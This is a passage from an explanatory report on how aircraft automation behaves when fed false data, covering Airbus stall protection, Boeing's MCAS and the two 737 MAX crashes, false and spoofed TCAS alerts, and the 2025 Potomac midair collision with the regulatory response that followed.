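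The co-pilot gradually pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet. This worked because a full pull commands the highest angle the software allows. That limit had been 5.8 degrees when the dive began and was evidently still above the frozen reading. At a higher speed the limit could also fall below the reading. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) warns that in the worst case even a full pull cannot stop the nose from dropping.

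The third sensor was working, but the computers were not using it in their calculations. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, they rejected it because it disagreed with the other two. The comparison assumes that the sensors fail independently. Ice can affect two at once, and the computers then discard the correct reading.

The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit connected to the third sensor, which was working correctly, but this had no effect. They later realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. The crew then switched off one of the units supplying false data, 55 minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. The controls changed to alternate law, which removed the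 protection, and the aircraft landed safely.

Airbus issued a procedure in December 2014 that told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and EASA made it compulsory. EASA later ordered airlines to replace the sensor types most prone to blockage. The FAA had already issued an emergency directive for the A320 family after all the angle-of-attack sensors on one aircraft became blocked during a climb and set off the same protection. Regulators had responded by requiring different mounting plates for the sensors, but the change did not prevent the blockage near Bilbao.

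### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the control column feel right. It was not envelope protection, which limits what the pilot can command.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explained that these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual conditions, such as when approaching a stall. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail to which the elevators are attached, so that the nose tended to drop and the pilot had to pull harder. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

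The original design had four weaknesses that made a false reading far more dangerous:

- **One sensor was enough.** The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS.
- **It repeated.** Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But using them reset the system, and if the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.
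- **Its movements added up.** MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount each time, regardless of how far it had already moved.
- **Its authority had grown.** Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, with a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low speeds, where control surfaces are less effective, and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

SCSC, a British club for engineers of safety-critical systems, puts the setting for level flight at around 5 units on the cockpit's trim scale and full nose-down at 0. One unit is roughly one degree, so two full uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. A pilot who had switched off the electric motor would need about 37 turns of a hand wheel to undo one activation.

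### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection against failure a system must have. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the column, retrim the aircraft immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. FAA guidance supported these assumptions.

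Boeing allowed three seconds for pilots to respond to the 737 MAX fault. Indonesian investigators found that two crews who experienced it on consecutive flights of the same aircraft took about eight seconds, according to Engineering News' *Indonesia report on 737 MAX crash faults Boeing design*. At roughly a quarter of a degree per second, the stabiliser moves about 0.75 degrees in three seconds and 2 degrees in eight. Boeing had an earlier warning in 2012, when, according to SCSC, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

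The simulator tests for the hazard rating left out much of what a real crew would face. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might trigger the movement. According to the NTSB, such a reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts. The tests also left out repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). An international review, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), found that Boeing had considered several activations no worse than one because it expected the crew to trim the aircraft fully after each.

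When Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

Airline pilots could not prepare for the failure because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The aircraft also had an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

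### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, but nobody noticed. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain stopped it with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Their report of the problems did not mention that they had used the switches or that the control column had shaken throughout the flight.

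A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning. The control column began to shake as the nose lifted, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. The crew trimmed the nose up, but MCAS activated again five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered almost every activation but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

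Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond, including by using the cutout switches, but a second crash followed on 10 March 2019. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. MCAS activated twice. The captain only partly corrected the first movement. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

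The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but also disconnected the electric trim they needed to correct the stabiliser's position, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

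The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently to the fault, and none in the way Boeing had assumed. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived it, and both fatal crews could have done some things better. But when two of three crews fail to manage an emergency that the designers considered manageable, it is more reasonable to blame the assumption than the crews. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators also criticised the pilots and the airline, but concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had been incorrect.

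Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that this made matters worse, because if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the rules themselves were defective. The report also blamed Boeing for a lack of transparency and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Its criticism of the rules is persuasive even without those charges, because FAA guidance had endorsed the assumption that pilots would trim immediately.

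### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020. Boeing made these main changes:

| Original problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS. | The software compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. |
| MCAS activated again after the pilot trimmed. | It can act only once until the angle of attack has returned to a low value. |
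| Repeated movements could overpower the column. | MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone. |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors often did not work. | The alert is standard on every aircraft. |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser and required a quick response. | The flight control computers check each other and shut down false commands. |
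| Crews had trouble recognising the failure. | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots must complete special training. |

Comparing the sensors would have prevented both crashes, since the readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. It would not detect two sensors stuck at the same wrong value, as happened near Bilbao. The limits on repetition and total movement are just as important because they reduce the harm when false data gets through.

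The redesigned software turns MCAS off when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because two readings alone are not enough to identify the false one. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* says the original fault was that MCAS reset when the pilot trimmed, but should have reset only after the angle of attack fell. Correcting that alone might have saved both aircraft, since a single activation was much easier to counter.

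### The safeguards MCAS lacked

Pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches or disconnect the trim motor, so in principle they had more freedom to override it than an Airbus hard limit allows. In practice these overrides worked poorly, because the trim switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds and pilots did not know the system existed.

Auto GCAS also moves the controls without a pilot's command, but under its do-no-harm rule it monitors its own data, and it shows the pilot when it is about to act. Airbus's protections at least compare readings from three sensors, and TCAS relies on a trained pilot to carry out its instructions. The original MCAS had no comparable check on its data and gave no notice of its actions.

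Boeing may also have removed an existing safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Satcom Guru's *737 MCAS Failure is an Option* (2018) inferred that Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS, because a pilot approaching a stall would normally be pulling back, which would have blocked MCAS whenever it was supposed to work. If so, a pilot surprised by the nose-down movement would also be surprised that pulling back did not stop it.

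### False TCAS alerts

TCAS cannot confirm that a radio reply comes from a real aircraft. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS alerts when no other aircraft was nearby. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to tests of anti-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy. He said the FAA had warned both against using the radio band involved because of the risk of interference. If he is right, the false alerts were accidental rather than an attempt to deceive the crews.

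*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of deliberate interference, using the standard ACAS X code and 6,000 recorded flight paths from six airports. The interference produced a false alert in 44 per cent of runs, and in 79 per cent of runs at lower altitudes. The aircraft deviated from its path by 590 feet on average. The simulations did not estimate how likely an attack is, and the researchers knew of no publicly reported attack on TCAS.

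A deviation of 590 feet is usually harmless in empty sky, but if another aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet away in the direction of the manoeuvre, it leaves only about 410 feet between them. The other aircraft's TCAS could then issue its own advisory, although the two systems would still coordinate. Smith and colleagues found that an attacker could not steer an aircraft with any precision.

Loss of trust may do more damage than the manoeuvres. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study with 30 pilots, in which crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to switch it to TA-only or standby, which would leave them exposed if a real collision threatened. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) also lists erosion of trust as a threat, along with autopilots that respond erratically to false advisories.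 The defences it lists include checking an aircraft's reported position against independent measurements and giving crews more support from controllers.

### Obeying an order that may be false

Neither ICAO's procedures nor the European rule lets pilots refuse an advisory merely because they suspect it is false. This can force a crew to follow an advisory they rightly suspect, but a crew can seldom be sure within the five seconds they have to respond, and failing to see another aircraft does not prove that none is there.

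The illustrative figures used earlier for the expected-value test give a rough idea of how sure a pilot should be that an advisory is false before refusing it. In that example, obeying an ordinary advisory did one unit of harm, through a needless manoeuvre, and refusing it did about ten on average because a few advisories were essential. If some advisories come from interference and there is no collision to avoid, obeying is still better until they make up about 90 per cent of the total. If obeying a false advisory does ten units of harm instead of one, for example by sending aircraft towards other traffic, the figure falls to about 47 per cent.

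A pilot who receives one unexpected advisory should therefore obey it. But when several crews in the same place report aircraft that do not exist, the next alert there is probably false too. Each crew sees only its own alert, while controllers and regulators can see the pattern, so they are better placed to suspend the duty to obey for a particular area and time. They can do this by telling crews to select the TA-only setting before entering the area. This also removes protection against real aircraft, however, and there had been a mid-air collision in Washington only weeks before the false alerts.

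### What the failures have in common

In each case the automation did what its designers had specified, but with false information. The designers had usually considered the basic failure but missed a particular combination: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, two sensors frozen at a similar angle, or repeated activations amid several other alarms. More testing would find some of these combinations, but no test programme can cover them all. Crews also needed time to work out what was wrong, and sometimes the aircraft was too low for them to have enough.

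The harm therefore depended heavily on how much the automation could do before someone stopped it. On Qantas 72 each command ended within seconds, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to a worse outcome. A false TCAS advisory typically moves an aircraft a few hundred feet. Near Bilbao the descent could have continued, but the aircraft was high enough for the captain to recover. MCAS could keep lowering the nose until the aircraft hit the ground, and this happened soon after takeoff.

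Defenders of automation can reply that people also die when it is removed. Air France 447 stalled after its protection had switched off, and 228 people died, whereas nobody died on the two Airbus flights where the automation lowered the nose because of false data. In 2012 an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without the crew noticing, and the angle-of-attack protection activated, according to the BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). The flight ended without injury or damage.

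A crash near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 supports both sides, because the crew died both from the failure of the aircraft's low-speed protection and from counting on it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water froze inside two of an A320's angle-of-attack sensors during a test flight. Unaware of this, the crew slowed the aircraft to check the protection. It did not work, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died. The fault was much like the one near Bilbao, but at low speed the frozen readings were too low to activate the protection.

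This reply is a good defence of envelope protection, which prevents fatal stalls, but a weak defence of the original MCAS. MCAS was meant to correct how the control column felt in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and losing it would have made almost no difference to an ordinary flight. By the expected-value test, a system with so little benefit should have had very little power to do harm.

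## Why advisories stop near the ground, and the 2025 Washington collision

Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS can warn a crew about other traffic but cannot tell them to climb or descend, because its designers judged that such instructions would do more harm than good at that height. Pilots and controllers therefore have to act without these instructions in the last seconds before a low-altitude collision. TCAS was working as designed on 29 January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided just under 300 feet above the Potomac River, near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

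### Which advisories stop, and why

The US investigators' final report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives these limits:

| Height above ground (feet) | What TCAS stops giving below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 | Orders to descend faster |
| 1,100 | Orders to descend |
| 1,000 | All resolution advisories |
| 500 | All spoken alerts, including "Traffic, traffic" |

The limits depend on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. A descending aircraft can receive resolution advisories down to 900 feet and spoken traffic advisories down to 400. A climbing aircraft can receive resolution advisories only from 1,100 feet and spoken traffic advisories only from 600. When the voice is off, a yellow "TRAFFIC" caution still appears on the display.

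Orders to descend stop first because they would send the aircraft towards the ground. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the limits on resolution advisories as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. Originally, aircraft waiting to take off set off advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so these alerts can be filtered out, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits.

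Other reasons for the limits still apply. Aircraft pass close together near airports, especially when pilots are keeping apart by eye, and TCAS does not account for this. A crew about to land has little attention to spare, and an order to climb would make them abandon the landing. TCAS normally gains the most separation by sending one aircraft up and the other down, which it can't do when both are too low for it to order a descent.

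### The collision

PSA Airlines was flying the jet, a CRJ700 with 64 people on board, for American Airlines. The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and the approach to runway 33 crossed a helicopter route along the river. The helicopter, an Army Black Hawk with a crew of three, was on an evaluation flight with night vision goggles.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
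|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, which is 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually. The controller agrees. |
| 26 | A conflict alert starts in the control tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew has the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's crew receives a traffic advisory at 448 feet. |
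| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. A helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch at that moment and blocks most of the message. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear visually. The controller agrees. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide. The helicopter's last recorded height is 278 feet. |

The traffic advisory came only 48 feet above the height at which TCAS would have stopped giving spoken alerts. The jet's crew did not mention it or discuss looking for the traffic. They were busy with the approach and had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to collide.

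The airline's manual required crews to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, so the NTSB thought this crew would probably have obeyed one. But the jet was too low to receive one. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what height resolution advisories stop, and only one knew. A pilot who does not know the limit may take the lack of a resolution advisory as a sign that the traffic is harmless.

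For almost two minutes, the helicopter's crew had been responsible for avoiding the jet. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The NTSB thinks the instructor had probably developed a habit of reporting traffic in sight before finding it. It concluded that relying on pilots' eyes as a main way to separate helicopters and aeroplanes there had created an unacceptable risk. Its press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), attributes the accident partly to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the army.

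### What other equipment would have done

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter using different collision avoidance systems, and the NTSB worked out what alerts an ADS-B In display would have given. ADS-B In equipment receives position broadcasts from other aircraft, which US rules already require of most aircraft in busy airspace.

| Equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 65% |
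| ACAS Xa on the jet, with today's limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the unfinished helicopter version, on the Black Hawk, with today's limits for the jet | Risk falls by more than 50% |
| ADS-B In display on the jet | Spoken alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |

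By a rough calculation, a resolution advisory would probably have helped. Just above its present limit, TCAS issues one about 15 seconds before the closest point of approach. At that moment, the jet was at about 415 feet and descending at about 500 feet per minute. If the crew had reacted after five seconds and climbed at 1,500 feet per minute, the jet would have been about 260 feet higher at the time of the collision. This assumes that the engines could deliver the necessary power at once. The limit would have to be below about 415 feet for the crew to receive this advisory, so even lowering it to 500 feet would have made no difference.

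The percentages apply only to this encounter, which the laboratory ran at least 100 times for each system with different sensor errors. They do not include the unnecessary orders that lower limits would cause on other flights. The simulated pilots also obeyed every resolution advisory, but fewer than half of real crews did so on the parallel approaches that Londner and Moss studied.

The NTSB calculated when ADS-B In alerts would have come, but not how much they would have reduced the risk. The extra time would have been valuable. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify another aircraft, recognise a collision course and get out of the way. After the actual traffic advisory, the jet's crew had only about 6 seconds to find the helicopter and still have 12.5 seconds left. The first ADS-B In alert would have given them about 46 seconds to find it, with the same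 margin.

It would also have told them where to look: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." The TCAS alert was only "Traffic, traffic", so a pilot had to check the display before looking outside. In field trials cited by the NTSB, traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective.

But the helicopter's crew had equipment of this kind. Their tablets could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound, and army pilots said they did not watch the tablets when flying low on these routes. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's failure to broadcast its position by ADS-B did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no ADS-B receiver and the controller could see the helicopter on radar. Ground stations could have relayed the helicopter's radar position to a jet with an ADS-B receiver.

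### What the investigators recommended

In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) made eight recommendations about this equipment:

- Three would give crews more information. The FAA should require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must broadcast their positions. It should also require traffic displays that show which way other aircraft are heading, and have traffic advisories announce where the traffic is.
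- Three concern ACAS X. The FAA should require it on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, then on existing ones. Helicopters in the busiest airspace should carry ACAS Xr once its standard is published.
- Two concern the height limits. The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories lower down and, if so, require the change.

The NTSB also recommended ADS-B In for military aircraft. It had already called for wider use of the technology, but the FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the collision, that existing requirements were adequate. At the investigative hearing, an FAA official supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must broadcast their positions.

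ACAS X will take longer to introduce. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB published its report. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, although manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. Fitting ADS-B In can also be difficult. For example, no certified equipment was available for the CRJ700 at the time of the accident.

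### The bills in Congress

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, according to ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026). The House developed a competing bill, the ALERT Act. In a letter, the NTSB refused to support the bill as first introduced, partly because it did not fully carry out the ADS-B In recommendation. After both chambers had passed their own bills, the NTSB pressed Congress to reconcile them, Ryan reported in July in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026).

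The pilots' union ALPA supports the Senate's requirement for equipment built into the cockpit and opposes House provisions that would allow portable receivers instead, according to *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* (Ryan, 2026). The Black Hawk's tablets went unheard, which supports the union's position but is weaker evidence against a portable receiver connected to the pilot's headset.

An army investigation released in October 2026 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that Congress had agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Lawmakers still had to settle the provisions for military aircraft, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American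 Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026). Cruz believed Congress could pass the bill by the end of the year.

Some airlines have installed ADS-B In without waiting for a law to require it. American Airlines has fitted it to more than 300 Airbus A321s. In trials with the FAA, it made arrivals more efficient, which gives airlines a commercial reason to buy it. airliners.de's *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach* (2026) quotes the head of the supplier Acron Technologies, who has an obvious interest in making demand look strong, as saying that he was in talks with most US airlines and might receive another order by the end of the year.

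### Gaps that remained in November 2026

When TCAS cannot issue instructions to pilots, more depends on route design and controllers. A committee of the US National Academies found continuing weaknesses in both, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). Over four days in November 2026, controllers at Reagan National assigned no altitudes to helicopters. One committee member, a former controller, said that the controllers did not issue proper clearances half the time. They were also not checking that the helicopter altitudes on their displays were correct.

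The written rules also conflict. After the accident, the FAA added "should" before every altitude on the helicopter route chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. But the army's 2007 agreement with the FAA makes the charted altitudes binding unless a controller authorises otherwise.

The FAA has abolished the route that the Black Hawk was following. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from an aircraft landing on runway 33. This was no more than the altimeter error that crews accept in checks on the ground.

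### More information or more authority

Most proposals that could take effect soon give crews earlier information and leave the decision to them. Walsh (2026) reports in *ALPA Renews Push for ADS-B In Mandate at Annual Safety Forum* that ALPA wants ADS-B In to supplement existing systems and pilots' judgement. Morast (2026) argues in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article promoting the technology, that earlier warnings let crews resolve conflicts before a TCAS alert leaves them only five seconds to respond.

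False alarms are another reason to give pilots information rather than orders near the ground. A needless ADS-B In alert usually distracts a crew for a moment, while a needless order to climb makes them abandon a landing and may send them towards other traffic. TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 300 feet at low altitude, so if it had been allowed to give orders closer to the ground, it might have ordered a climb whenever a helicopter on the old route passed beneath a landing jet. The false TCAS alerts near the same airport a month after the collision could also have become orders.

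But traffic information prevents a collision only if somebody acts on it. The controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet almost two minutes before the collision, and they still did not avoid it. The FAA advises crews not to use an ADS-B In display to separate themselves from traffic or to depart from a clearance, so a crew that hears an alert but cannot find the other aircraft might do no more than ask the controller. One PSA captain told investigators that he trusted the tower "one hundred percent", and that if he received a traffic advisory while circling to runway 33, he would watch for the other aircraft but continue to trust the controller.

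Earlier alerts may also produce more false alarms, because more of the conflicts they predict will resolve themselves. Controllers already have this problem, and the NTSB cited research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of their conflict alerts are needless. In the half hour before the collision, the conflict alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions.

Requiring ADS-B In first is still reasonable, because suppliers can already fit it to many airliners and its errors are less dangerous. But for this encounter, at least, the simulations support lowering the altitude limits on advisories more strongly than providing information alone. One of the original reasons for the limits also no longer applies. The FAA could test the remaining reasons by running ACAS Xa on recorded approaches to busy airports, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet. If it rarely issued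 a climb advisory when the aircraft were safely separated, there would be little reason to keep the present limits.
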